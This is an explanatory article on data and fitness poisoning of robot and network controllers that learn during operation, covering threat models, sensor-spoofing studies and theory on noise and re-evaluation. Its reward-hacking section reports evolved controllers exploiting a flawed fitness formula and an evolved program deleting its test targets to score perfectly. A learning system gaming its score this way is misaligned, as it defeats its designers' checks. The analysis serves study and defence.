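# Poisoned objectives and sensor data in controllers that learn or evolve during operation

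## How controllers learn or evolve while they operate

A controller, such as a thermostat or a car's cruise control, is a program or circuit that turns measurements of a system into commands for that system. Engineers call the controlled system the plant, which can be a boiler, an aircraft, a network link or the body of a robot. Most controllers stay as their designers left them, but some keep changing using data gathered during operation, which is called online adaptation. Many of these controllers try a variation, score it from sensor readings, and keep it if it scores well.

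Online adaptation helps a machine cope with wear, damage and unforeseen surroundings. But it also allows poisoning, in which someone deliberately falsifies the sensor readings or scores that the controller learns from in order to change what it learns. A failing sensor can do much the same damage without an attacker.

### A small robot in a corridor

The basic control loop consists of sensing, computation and actuation, according to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to a control textbook. *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent* (Floreano and Mondada, 1994) provides a simple example. Its robot, the Khepera, is a disc 55 mm across, with two driven wheels and eight infrared sensors whose readings rise as a surface comes near. The robot had to keep moving round a narrow corridor without touching the walls.

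The plant here is the robot's body together with the corridor. The controller is a small neural network, a formula with adjustable numbers (its weights) that turns the eight sensor readings into two wheel speeds. The robot's movement changes the readings, and the network uses the new readings to compute the next speeds, which makes this a feedback loop. Even with a fixed controller, feedback can carry sensor noise into the behaviour of the whole system, a drawback listed on FBSwiki.

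Designers usually set a controller's weights before the robot is deployed. *Signaling and Social Learning in Swarms of Robots* (2024), for instance, observes that the control rules in robot swarms generally do not change after deployment. In *Evolutionary online behaviour learning and adaptation in real robots*, Silva, Correia and Christensen (2017) argue that fixed rules leave robots unable to adjust to an unexpected obstacle or a failing motor. Sofge, Potter and colleagues (2007), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics*, give drifting or malfunctioning sensors as another reason to let a robot keep learning. But a robot adapting to a bad sensor may have to judge its attempts by that sensor's readings.

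### The adaptive loop

Let θ (theta) stand for everything in the controller that can change, which for the Khepera means the network's weights. Let y stand for the sensor readings and u for the commands. At each moment t the controller computes

u(t) = π(y(t), θ),

where π is the fixed recipe that turns readings into commands once θ is given. After a trial of some seconds, the learner boils down what happened to one number,

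J = g(readings, commands),

and uses it to change the parameters:

θ_new = F(θ, readings, J).

The new parameters then drive the plant, the plant produces new readings, and the cycle repeats. J is the objective signal, the number the controller adjusts its parameters to improve. Researchers call it fitness in evolution, reward in reinforcement learning, and utility or cost elsewhere. When J is a cost, improving it means reducing it.

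For the Khepera, Floreano and Mondada defined fitness as

Φ = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i).

V is the average speed of the wheels, Δv is the difference between their speeds, and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The product is high only if the robot moves fast, fairly straight and clear of the walls.

Both the sensor readings and the objective signal in this loop can be false. Someone may alter the score in memory, or on its way to the learner, while every sensor works perfectly. But the two inputs are often hard to separate, because the score may itself be computed from sensor readings. Floreano and Mondada built Φ from quantities measured on the robot so that the robot could assess itself without an outside operator. Silva and colleagues used a close variant of Φ on another small robot, the Thymio II, where the same seven infrared sensors feed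 both the network and the score.

A single faulty sensor can then both hide a wall from the network and raise the robot's score for skimming it. Suppose the robot skims a wall with V = 0.8, Δv = 0.04 and a reading of 0.75 from the sensor facing the wall. Its fitness is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.16. If that sensor fails and reads zero, and the next most active one reads 0.25, the same path scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.48. Measured fitness, the score the algorithm receives, has tripled, although true fitness, meaning how well the candidate performs, is as low as before.

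### Variation and selection on board a robot

An evolutionary algorithm changes θ by making altered copies of it (variation) and keeping the ones that score best (selection). Floreano and Mondada kept a population of networks and bred from the better ones, running the genetic algorithm on a workstation connected to the robot by cable. A (1+1) algorithm, about the smallest possible, has one parent and one offspring and keeps the better of the two. In *Embedded Evolutionary Robotics*, Montanier and Bredeche (2009) tested one on a four-wheeled robot with a modest microcontroller. The parent is called the incumbent. It is the candidate controller currently kept as the best found, and the algorithm stores its score.

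1. The algorithm copies the incumbent's weights and adds random numbers drawn from a bell curve of width σ (sigma). The result is the challenger.
2. The challenger drives the robot for seven seconds without a score. Nobody carries the robot back to a starting line, so the last candidate may have left it facing a wall, and this recovery period gives the challenger time to get clear.
3. The challenger drives for another seven seconds while the algorithm adds up its fitness.
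4. If the total is strictly higher than the incumbent's stored score, the challenger becomes the incumbent and σ drops to its minimum, which keeps the search close to the new find. Otherwise the algorithm discards the challenger and doubles σ, so the next one will differ more.

With a set probability, the algorithm runs the incumbent again instead of a challenger and overwrites the incumbent's stored score with the new one. It does this because the result of a short trial depends heavily on luck. A poor controller can score well on an open stretch of floor, so measured fitness can differ from true fitness even when every sensor is accurate. In one of Montanier and Bredeche's simulated runs, a lucky candidate became the incumbent at evaluation 126, and a re-evaluation at 132 showed that its score had been too high.

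Their version also restarts from random weights after the incumbent has been re-evaluated seven times, because the search has probably stalled by then. In another run without that rule, an incumbent found at evaluation 180 was not replaced until evaluation 538. The test on the physical robot lasted 70 minutes, enough for about 300 turns of fourteen seconds, and produced controllers that avoided walls with no human intervention.

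Larger evolutionary algorithms also run on real robots. Silva and colleagues used one that keeps a population and lets the networks grow. It ran 120 trials of 30 seconds each in an hour, and when it started from random networks, 38 per cent of the trials in the obstacle task met the researchers' standard for success. In the rest, the robot drove poorly, which is a persistent drawback of learning on the real plant. Robots in a group can also pass controllers to one another, as Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2018) describe in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*.

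### Other ways to update

In reinforcement learning, the learner receives rewards as it acts and estimates which actions tend to bring more reward. The simplest case is the bandit, a repeated choice among a few options. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) gives the formula for updating a bandit's estimates. If an option has averaged a reward of μ over n tries and the next try yields r, the new estimate is (nμ + r)/(n + 1). A common rule adds a bonus to the estimates of options with few tries, then picks the option with the highest total. Full reinforcement learners face many situations as well as many actions, and often store their estimates, or the policy that chooses the actions, in a neural network.

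A self-tuning optimiser can get by with much less. It nudges a setting up by a small amount a, measures the objective, nudges the setting down by the same amount, and measures again. Then it moves in whichever direction measured better:

θ_new = θ + k × [J(θ + a) − J(θ − a)] / 2a,

where k sets the step size. For the robot, θ might be the cruising speed. An error that raises both scores equally cancels out of this formula, while an error in only one of them can reverse the direction of the step. Extremum seeking is a continuous relative of the method, with a small steady oscillation in place of separate nudges.

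Engineers have worked on adaptive control since the 1950s. *From Model-Based and Adaptive Control to Evolving Fuzzy Control* (Leite, Škrjanc and Gomide, 2025) distinguishes direct methods, which adjust the controller's gains (how strongly it reacts) from the plant's observed behaviour, from indirect methods, which first estimate a model of the plant and then derive the controller from it. Classical schemes of both kinds adjust parameters but not structure. In model reference adaptive control, the designer specifies how the plant should respond, and the algorithm tunes the gains to reduce the difference between that response and the measured one. Because the objective is computed directly from the measurement, a false measurement also makes the objective false. An early warning about tuning gains by rule of thumb came in 1967, when an experimental X-15 aircraft with such an "adaptive" controller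 crashed (*Regret Analysis*, 2025). *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) treats reinforcement learning as overlapping with adaptive control and complementary to it.

Software agents store much of what they learn as code, text or records that they rewrite, so θ is a library of skills or notes rather than a list of weights. The robot-manipulation agent in *Zetta ζ* (2026) improves over repeated attempts without changing the parameters of its underlying policy. It also learns its critics, which are pieces of code that judge the attempts, so the function g that produces the score can change too. In *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (2026), memory, choice of task and model all update during operation, and a change in one spreads to the others through action and feedback. A false entry in memory could presumably spread the same way. *Silicon Language* (2026) extends selection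 to packets of stored knowledge, which gain or lose fitness according to reports from the robots that try them. That loop is still mostly a design, since the experiment involved two robots and one deployment cycle.

### How a false input outlasts its cause

If tape covers one of the Khepera's sensors and the robot's weights are fixed, it steers badly until the tape is removed, then steers as before. Any damage from hitting a wall in the meantime remains, but θ is unchanged. Zhu makes the same distinction for machine learning in general, between attacks on the input to a finished model, which leave the model unmodified, and poisoning of the training data, which produces a different model.

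A learner carries the effect of false input forward in its parameters. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) write the update as θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), z(t)), where z(t) is the latest data point. The attacker replaces z(t) with another value, which affects every later θ. An attacker who can observe θ can also choose each false value based on how the learner responded to the last, in effect treating the learner as the plant in a control problem.

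How long a false score affects a learner depends on how the learner updates its estimate. If it moves a running estimate a tenth of the way towards each new score, one false score shifts the estimate by a tenth of the error, and about 12 per cent of that shift remains after twenty accurate scores.

A robot can still lose a good controller to a temporary sensor fault. Suppose one of its sensors sticks at 1, the reading for contact with a wall. Then 1 − i is zero, and every controller scores zero. No challenger can beat the incumbent, so it survives at first, but after seven re-evaluations Montanier and Bredeche's restart rule would replace it with random weights. Even if the sensor were repaired a minute later, someone would have to restore the old controller from the record of past champions that their program keeps.

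False inputs also affect which data the learner gathers next, because its parameters determine its actions. A bandit that underestimates an option will try it less often, and so has fewer chances to correct the mistake. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) calculates the resulting bias when the data are honest. A learner samples an option whose true average payoff is zero. It takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the mean final estimate across learners is −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of learners underestimate the option.

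Denrell's bias arises from chance alone and disappears as samples accumulate, but the same arithmetic would apply to a falsified early score. A falsely low score tends to persist because the learner stops testing that option, while a falsely high score leads to more trials, which expose the error. The (1+1) algorithm is an extreme case because it re-evaluates the incumbent but never retests a discarded challenger.

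*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also reports that excessive training on an agent's first interactions can ruin the rest of its learning. An affected agent went on to collect data that were good enough to learn from, but could not make use of them itself. The cause is less settled. According to *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, recent work puts less blame on early overfitting and more on measurable changes inside the network, such as dead neurons and growing weights. These findings concern ordinary training data, so they bear on poisoning only indirectly, but they suggest that good data later on may not be enough to repair a learner. The harm from a continuing attack can also increase abruptly as the attack gets stronger. In a simple model, *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) found that accuracy dropped dramatically once the attack's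 strength passed a critical point.

Discarding the changes a controller makes during a run can limit the damage from false feedback. *Why Evolve When You Can Adapt?* (Hammami, Barbulescu and colleagues, 2025) evolves a network for a simulated e-puck robot in advance, then lets its weights shift during each run at a rate that depends on live fitness F. The rate is the base rate multiplied by F or by 0.2, whichever is larger, so a false fitness of 0.9 in place of 0.1 would make the weights shift four and a half times as fast. After the task the robot returns to its evolved weights, so the false score could distort only that run, but the robot also loses anything useful it learned.

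## What separates poisoning from noise, faults and reward hacking

A false score can come from an attacker, a worn sensor or chance, and in every case the learner receives an ordinary-looking number. Whether the score counts as poisoning depends on how it became false and how it affected the controller.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines poisoning as interference with a model during training and treats deployment as a separate, later stage. Controllers that adapt online don't separate the two stages, because they train on data they gather during operation. For such controllers, poisoning means deliberately altering the data or scores they learn from to change what they learn.

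An example shows why the definition needs its last clause. Suppose the incumbent in a (1+1) algorithm has a stored score of 0.30 and a challenger earns 0.20. If an attacker adds 0.05 to the challenger's score, the outcome doesn't change, because the total is still below 0.30 and the algorithm discards the challenger. If the attacker adds 0.15, the challenger replaces the incumbent as the robot's controller, and later challengers will be variations on it.

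An attacker might also overwrite the controller's parameters directly, which *Adversarial Machine Learning* classifies as model poisoning. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) treats data poisoning as the more realistic threat because the attacker needs to influence only the data stream, not the learning algorithm.

### Noise, faults and real change

Random noise pushes scores up as often as down, so repeated trials average it out. If single scores scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean of 25 trials scatters by only 0.02. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, point out that most reinforcement learning methods allow for noise of this kind. Corruption is harder to handle because the observed reward may be wrong on average. They write

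observed reward = C_s(true reward),

where s is the situation the learner is in and C_s is whatever the corruption does to rewards there. If C_s adds 0.1 in some situation, it adds 0.1 on every visit, and 25 trials give the same wrong answer as one.

However, a consistent error misleads selection only if it differs between the candidates being compared. An error that is the same for every candidate cancels out, as it does in the self-tuning optimiser. A fault that begins partway through a run can make the error differ, because challengers with inflated scores then compete against an incumbent whose stored score is accurate.

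The same sensor error can change different robots' scores by different amounts. Floreano and Mondada's formula multiplies speed, straightness and distance from walls. Two robots that drive equally straight (Δv = 0.04) both get 0.8 for straightness. The fast one has V = 0.8 and a highest proximity reading of 0.6, so it scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.256. The cautious one has V = 0.5 and a reading of 0.3, so it scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28. If every proximity sensor reads 0.2 too low, the fast robot scores 0.384 and the cautious one 0.36, so the algorithm keeps the robot that drives closer to walls. An attacker could produce the same result, but it is a fault if the sensors are just old.

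Real change in the plant or its surroundings also shifts the scores, and the learner should respond to it. If the corridor floor becomes slippery, the incumbent controller's lower score is accurate, and a controller suited to the new floor should replace it. But a learner that adapts to real change will also adapt to a convincing imitation. Vassilev and colleagues describe this problem in software that detects attacks on industrial plants. Engineers often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its normal signals drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector later misses the real attack.

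### Fooling a fixed controller

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to fool a model that has finished training. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged, as does tape over a sensor on a robot with fixed weights. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) places these attacks in the inference phase, when a model is making decisions, and data poisoning in the training phase.

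When a controller learns during operation, one false reading can distort both its control actions and its learning. One way to separate the two effects is to stop the falsification and compare the controller's parameters with those of an identical controller that received unfalsified data. If the parameters match, the attack affected the controller's actions only while it lasted.

### A loophole in an honest score

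Learners also find ways to score well without doing what the designer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag (2003), in *Evolving Symbolic Controllers*, ran into it while evolving obstacle avoidance for a simulated Khepera. At each time step their controller chose to go forward, go backward or turn, and the fitness function added up

|V| × (1 − √Δv).

This is Floreano and Mondada's formula without the term for nearness to walls. Godzik and colleagues left that term out because a trial ended as soon as the robot hit something, so a robot could collect a high total only by avoiding obstacles.

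In half of the first runs, evolution produced robots that shuttled forward and backward at full speed. The fitness formula used the absolute value of the speed, so moving backward scored as much as moving forward, and shuttling in place kept the robot away from walls. A physical robot would lose speed each time it reversed, but the simulator did not model inertia. Controllers without a backward action could not shuttle. Conventional networks, which set the wheel speeds directly, evolved this behavior only when they had more than 20 hidden neurons and a wider range of weights to search. Godzik and colleagues prevented it by letting fitness rise only while the robot moved forward.

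Nobody falsified anything in this experiment. The simulator supplied the correct wheel speeds and the program did the sum correctly, so checking the data would not have exposed a problem. The designers had to notice the behaviour and change the formula. Such cases are common enough that *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) uses misspecified fitness functions as one of the four categories for its 32 anecdotes.

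The post *Reward hacking and Goodhart's law by evolutionary algorithms* quotes one of those anecdotes that is harder to classify. The fitness function compared each program's output with a target stored in a text file. One evolved program deleted the target files, and soon many plainly broken programs had perfect scores. The learner's own variation caused this, so it is reward hacking. But the deletion also made other programs' scores false, just as it would have if an intruder had deleted the files to poison the objective.

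### The threat model

Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and wants, what they can alter, and how much of it they can alter. A claim that a controller resists poisoning means little without a threat model.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know. White-box attackers know everything about the learning system, black-box attackers know almost nothing about its workings, and grey-box attackers fall in between. The white-box case is often unrealistic, but it lets researchers test a defence against the worst case. An attacker who starts with little knowledge can still be a threat, because they can learn by watching how the system responds. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites several studies in which the attacker starts without a model of the learner's environment and works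 out the attack through interaction.

What the attacker can alter depends on where in the loop they have access. The examples here are hypothetical attacks on Khepera robots.

| Point of access | Example |
|---|---|
| Physical stimulus | A pulsed infrared lamp imitates the reflection from a nearby wall. |
| Sensor | A film over one sensor lowers its readings. |
| Network message | An intruder rewrites a score on its way from the robot to the workstation. |
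| Participant's report | One robot in a group passes on a poor controller with a high score attached. |
| Stored log | Someone edits the incumbent's saved score. |

These points of access need different protection. A digital signature on each message would reveal that the score had been rewritten, but it would not detect the false reading caused by the lamp, because the robot would sign that reading itself.

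The attack budget limits how often, or by how much, the attacker may alter data. Suppose one attacker may change 3 scores out of 300 by any amount, while another may change all 300 by at most 0.01 each. The first can get a terrible challenger to replace the incumbent, at least until a re-evaluation with unaltered scores. The second can only change the outcome of close comparisons, but can do so throughout the run, including during re-evaluations. A defence that flags extreme scores would catch the first attacker and probably miss the second.

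Attackers also have different goals. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) separates availability attacks, which make a model worse in general, from integrity attacks, which implant a chosen behaviour. A backdoor is an implanted behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker has picked. For example, a robot might drive normally until it sees a certain pattern of light. An attacker may also try to make a feedback loop unstable, for example by pushing the controller's learned gains so high that the plant starts to oscillate. Availability attacks are the easiest of these to notice. Vassilev and colleagues write that ordinary performance measures usually reveal them, whereas poisoning aimed at a few chosen cases is notoriously hard to defend against.

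### Evidence that attackers can reach the sensors

An attacker needs an ordinary computer intrusion to alter a stored score, but can alter a sensor's readings from outside the machine, as researchers have shown many times. In *Injected and Delivered*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018) used sound to disturb motion sensors, which contain a tiny mass on springs that vibrates at certain frequencies. They did not touch the devices or read their internal data, although they assumed that an attacker could study an identical device beforehand. Sound affected 23 of the 25 devices they tested, and the researchers had some control over what 17 of them did. For example, they could drive the motors of self-balancing personal transporters.

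*Trick or Heat?* (2019) describes experimental attacks on an infant incubator, in which a transmitter in the adjacent room lowered the skin-temperature reading by 4.5 °C or raised it by 3.4 °C. When the reading was too high, the control loop responded as designed and let the real temperature fall as low as 29 °C, and no alarm went off.

*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and that many robots use to locate themselves. The attacker knows the robot's route and LiDAR model but has no access to its software or data. A laser beside the route adds a false wall that appears to move towards or away from the robot. Localisation software discards points that jump too far between scans, so the attacker keeps the wall's movement just within that limit. With a limit of 1 metre and a scan every tenth of a second,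 the attack worked best when the wall moved at 9.8 metres per second, or 0.98 metres per scan.

In an indoor test with real equipment, the attack caused position errors of at least 3 metres in nearly 100 per cent of runs with each of three localisation programs. Each recording of sensor data was analysed 100 times, so the runs represent far fewer physical attacks. Nagata and colleagues expect the method to work less well on newer LiDARs that randomise the timing of their pulses. In simulation, comparing the LiDAR's position estimate with data from motion sensors caught 97 per cent of attacks.

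A successful attack on a sensor may not harm the machine as a whole. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks against self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. They stress that an error matters only if it survives the later stages of processing. Other sensors may outweigh it, or it may last for too few frames to have an effect. They grade errors by precision, continuity and intensity, and at the lowest intensity an error is either unobservable or looks just like an ordinary fault.

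None of these three experiments tested whether false readings changed a learning controller, so they show that an attacker can access sensors but don't demonstrate poisoning. Learning could make small errors more useful to an attacker, because a bias too small to push a vehicle off course might still decide which of two similar candidates survives.

### Cases that strain the definition

Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot that finds it can get the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. Something similar could happen to an evolving Khepera. If vibration at full speed cut the power to its proximity sensors, they would all read zero. A robot pushing straight into a wall with its wheels spinning would then get the highest possible score, because the formula measures wheel speed.

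Random controllers would rarely trigger this fault, but selection favours those that do. If one challenger in a hundred drives fast enough to trigger it, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one will do so in 300 trials. Once that challenger becomes the incumbent, re-evaluation does not help. It corrects for luck, which varies between trials, but this error recurs whenever the controller drives at full speed.

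By the definition above, this is a fault that the learner exploits. If a saboteur had loosened the power cable in the hope that evolution would exploit it, the same events would be poisoning, though the learner would receive identical data and end up with the same controller. The effect on learning depends on how strongly the learner's choices influence the error and how long the error persists. Everitt and colleagues accordingly treat broken sensors, software bugs, badly specified rewards and hijacked reward channels as a single problem. Vassilev and colleagues, who write about security, leave accidental flaws out of their taxonomy.

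Intent matters to an investigator because a technician who replaces a loose cable can expect the trouble to stop, while a saboteur may move on to another sensor or adapt to the new check. But the investigator will often need evidence from outside the data, such as tool marks or access records, to establish intent, and some manipulation is provably undetectable from the data alone.

Another awkward case is an adversary who changes the real environment but leaves every measurement accurate. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* lists this as environment poisoning, alongside attacks on rewards and on the learner's actions. For example, someone could clear the obstacles from the corridor whenever a reckless challenger is driving and put them back afterwards. The sensors would be accurate and the score would correctly describe the trial, but it would be a misleading guide to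 how the robot will drive on an ordinary day. Similarly, a network controller can accurately measure packet losses that an attacker caused.

It makes sense to count this as poisoning, because someone deliberately altered the data the learner would otherwise have gathered. The case also shows that true fitness has to be defined for the conditions in which the controller will work. If the obstacles were gone permanently, a faster and less careful robot might suit the corridor, and the learner would then be adapting correctly to a deliberate change.

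A group of ten robots might exchange controllers along with their scores. Nine report an accurate 0.5, but the tenth has a miscalibrated sensor and reports 0.7 for a controller that also deserves 0.5. The error is accidental, so this is not poisoning. If the others copy whichever controller has the highest score, they will always pick the tenth robot's, but if they average the scores to judge how the group is doing, the error raises the result by only 0.02.

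In distributed computing, a Byzantine participant is a member that may report anything, including deliberate falsehoods. The miscalibrated robot is a mild case, because its error follows a fixed rule that a calibration test could reveal and correct. A liar could report honestly during the test and resume lying afterwards. A group designed to tolerate Byzantine participants does not need to distinguish faulty members from liars, provided there are few enough of them in total.

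## How false fitness values change which candidates survive

Evolutionary algorithms mostly use fitness scores to compare candidates, so a false score has no effect unless it changes the outcome of a comparison. Suppose five controllers have true fitness 0.60, 0.58, 0.56, 0.30 and 0.10, and the algorithm keeps the best two. If an attacker adds 0.40 to the lowest score, that score rises to 0.50 and the same two controllers survive. If the attacker instead adds 0.03 to the score of 0.56, that score rises to 0.59 and its controller survives in place of the one with 0.58.

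An error of 0.03 is enough there because the scores near the top are close together. For the same reason, the swap lowers true fitness by only 0.02. To get the worst controller into the top two, the attacker would have to add more than 0.48 to its score.

Some algorithms also use the size of the scores. If each controller gets offspring in proportion to its score, adding 0.40 to the worst controller's score raises its share of the offspring from about 5 to about 20 per cent, although it still ranks only fourth.

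### Keeping a score or measuring it again

A false score does damage for longer if the algorithm never re-evaluates the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent in a (1+1) algorithm has a true fitness of 0.60 and an accurate stored score. A challenger has a true fitness of 0.50, but an attacker changes its trial score to 0.65, so it becomes the incumbent. Without re-evaluation, the algorithm compares every later challenger with 0.65. It discards a challenger with a true fitness of 0.62, even though that challenger is better than any controller the robot has had so far, and the robot keeps driving with the controller whose true fitness is 0.50.

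A higher false score would block more challengers. Floreano and Mondada's fitness formula cannot produce a value above 1, so if the attacker reported a single false score of 1, no accurate score could beat it and the evolution would end.

Re-evaluation replaces the false 0.65 with an accurate 0.50, so the challenger with a true fitness of 0.62 can then win. The old controller, with a true fitness of 0.60, is still lost unless the program kept a copy.

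However, each re-evaluation also gives the attacker another chance to lower a good incumbent's score. Suppose the original incumbent, with a true fitness of 0.60, is re-evaluated and the attacker changes the result to 0.45. The next challenger, with a true fitness of 0.50, then wins with an unaltered score. The robot ends up with the same poor controller as before, but anyone who checks the new incumbent's score will find it correct. If the attacker can alter one evaluation in a hundred, at random, an incumbent evaluated once has a 1 per cent chance of receiving a false score. After 50 re-evaluations, the chance of at least one false score is 39 per cent.

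The difference matters just as much when the attacker can shift each score by at most 0.01. Without re-evaluation, this attacker can do very little damage if the incumbent's true fitness is 0.60. The incumbent's stored score is at least 0.59, and any replacement must have a higher one. No stored score is more than 0.01 too high, so true fitness never falls below 0.58.

With re-evaluation, the small errors can add up. If the attacker subtracts 0.01 from the score of an incumbent worth 0.60 and adds 0.01 to the score of a challenger worth 0.585, the challenger wins by 0.595 to 0.59. Twenty such replacements would lower true fitness from 0.60 to 0.30 if mutation kept supplying slightly worse challengers.

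### Random errors and the case against re-evaluation

Theorists have studied re-evaluation on problems simple enough for proofs. In two standard problems, OneMax and LeadingOnes, a candidate is a string of n bits. OneMax counts all the ones in the string, and LeadingOnes counts only those before the first zero, so the string 1110111000 scores 6 on OneMax and 3 on LeadingOnes. LeadingOnes represents tasks in which the algorithm has to get a series of decisions right in order, and a single wrong bit early in the string can remove most of the score.

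In the simplest noise model, one-bit noise, the evaluation has probability q of returning the score of a copy of the string with one randomly chosen bit flipped. Otherwise the score is correct.

Sudholt (2018), in *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise*, analysed a (1+1) algorithm that re-evaluates the incumbent at every comparison. For q up to 1/2, its expected time to solve LeadingOnes is

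Θ(n²) × exp(Θ(min{qn², n})),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The time stays polynomial in n only if q is at most of order (log n)/n².

The reason is that one false fitness value can erase much of the algorithm's progress. Suppose the incumbent has 60 leading ones out of 100 bits, and noise flips its tenth bit during a re-evaluation. Its fitness then appears to be 9, so an offspring that has really lost its twentieth bit, and has a fitness of 19, replaces it, and the algorithm loses 41 leading ones.

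The algorithm more or less needs a long stretch without errors to finish. Without noise it takes about n² evaluations. If each evaluation is wrong with probability q, the chance that n² in a row are all correct is roughly exp(−qn²). When q = (ln n)/n², this chance is 1/n. For n = 100, q is then about 0.00046 and about one stretch in a hundred is free of errors, so the algorithm finishes after a tolerable number of attempts. If 1 per cent of evaluations are wrong, the chance falls to about exp(−100). Sudholt proved a lower bound of the same form, so the algorithm cannot finish much faster than this estimate implies.

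Antipov and Doerr (2025), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, studied the same problem without re-evaluation. Their algorithm stores the incumbent's first score and keeps it until an offspring scores at least as well. They proved that this version can cope with a constant noise rate, meaning one that does not have to shrink as n grows. For one-bit noise, and mutations that flip one random bit, the expected number of iterations is at most

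(1 + q)n² / (1 − q)² + 3q / (2(1 − q)).

With n = 100 and q = 0.2, the first term is 1.2 × 10,000 / 0.64 = 18,750 and the second is less than 1. The bound is 10,000 without noise, so it less than doubles when a fifth of all evaluations are wrong.

The proof follows the stored score, which can be correct, too low or too high. When it is correct, the chance that the next iteration makes it too high is at most q/n, and the chance that it becomes too low is also at most q/n. When it is wrong, each iteration has a chance of at least (1 − q)/n of putting it right, so a correction takes at most n/(1 − q) iterations on average. The average time from one correct state to the next is therefore at most

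1 + (2q/n) × n/(1 − q) = (1 + q)/(1 − q),

which is 1.5 iterations for q = 0.2. From each correct state, the algorithm has a chance of (1 − q)/n, or 0.008, of making real progress straight away. It therefore needs about 125 such states, or 187.5 iterations, for each of the 100 levels.

False high scores are easy to correct here because each one is the true score of a very similar string. Suppose the algorithm evaluates 1110111000, which has a true value of 3, but noise flips the fourth bit and the string gets a score of 7. If a later mutation flips the same bit, the offspring has a true value of 7, so it replaces the incumbent and its score is accurate.

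Antipov and Doerr also compared the two versions in experiments with up to 512 bits, 128 runs per setting, and noise that could flip any number of bits. When noise affected about one evaluation in 512, the version with re-evaluation never solved the 512-bit problem within the limit of 100n² iterations, and on average got 59 per cent of the way. When noise affected about 63 per cent of evaluations, its average best result was below 10 per cent. At that noise level, the version without re-evaluation solved the problem within the limit in every run except one 256-bit run, which finished later.

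These results do not settle the matter for controllers. The function in the proof never changes, but a robot may need to re-evaluate its incumbent because the floor has become slippery. Keeping old scores can also fail under random noise. Sudholt describes earlier work on an ant-inspired shortest-path algorithm in which random delays lengthened the journeys. The noise could lead the ants onto a worse path for an exponentially long time, and re-evaluation solved this problem.

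### When an adversary chooses the errors

Antipov and Doerr's proof depends on noise being unlikely to flip one particular bit. Under one-bit noise, an offspring gets too high a score only if the noise flips its first zero, which happens with probability at most q/n. With n = 100 and q = 0.2, that is 0.002 per evaluation. An adversary who controls the same fifth of evaluations and can flip only one bit in each would choose the first zero every time. This raises the probability to 0.2, so the q/n bound no longer holds.

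If an incumbent has 60 leading ones and an accurate score, six in ten mutations break one of those ones. When the adversary controls the evaluation of such an offspring, they can flip the broken bit back for scoring, so the offspring also scores 60. The algorithm accepts ties, so the offspring replaces the incumbent. If the mutation broke the fifth bit, the new incumbent's true score is 4. The adversary can cause such a replacement about once in eight iterations, compared with about once in 830 under random noise.

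The algorithm can still recover. In each iteration, the mutation that repairs the broken bit occurs and is evaluated correctly with probability 0.008, so recovery takes 125 iterations on average. This only delays an offline search, but a robot learning during operation would be driving with the broken controller in the meantime.

Recovery becomes much harder if the false score belongs to a string several mutations away. This happened by chance in the one late run in Antipov and Doerr's experiments. Three of the bits counted as ones in the incumbent's score were actually zeros, and the chance of correcting all three in one iteration was of order 1/n³. The run took 9.1 million iterations, whereas a noiseless run on a problem of that size takes about 56,000.

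An adversary who can report any score can stop the search. Suppose a string with 40 zeros gets a score of 100 out of 100. Only the string of all ones can match that score, and no single-bit mutation can produce it from a string with 40 zeros. The algorithm rejects every correctly scored string in between, so it never finishes. One false score is enough, although the theorem allows thousands of random ones. Re-evaluating the incumbent would fix this problem, but it would also give the adversary another chance to falsify its score.

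### Populations and dishonest evaluators

Larger populations are a good defence against random errors. Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova (2024), in *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise*, analysed two algorithms that produce λ (lambda) offspring from one parent per generation. The (1+λ) algorithm keeps the best of the parent and its offspring. It is elitist, meaning the parent survives until an offspring scores at least as well. The (1,λ) algorithm always discards the parent and keeps the best offspring. Both can solve OneMax at constant noise rates without a substantial slowdown, as long as λ grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n.

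Sudholt explains that extra offspring help because some of them are exact copies of the parent. With 100 bits and a 1 per cent chance of flipping each, 37 per cent of offspring are copies. If the algorithm makes ten offspring and a fifth of evaluations are wrong, at least one copy has a 97 per cent chance of getting a correct score. The algorithm is therefore unlikely to lose the parent's progress because of a single low score for the parent.

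If ten computers each evaluate one offspring and the highest score wins, an adversary who controls one computer can decide the result in every generation by reporting a top score. The designers could have several computers evaluate each candidate and vote on its score, but this multiplies the computation required.

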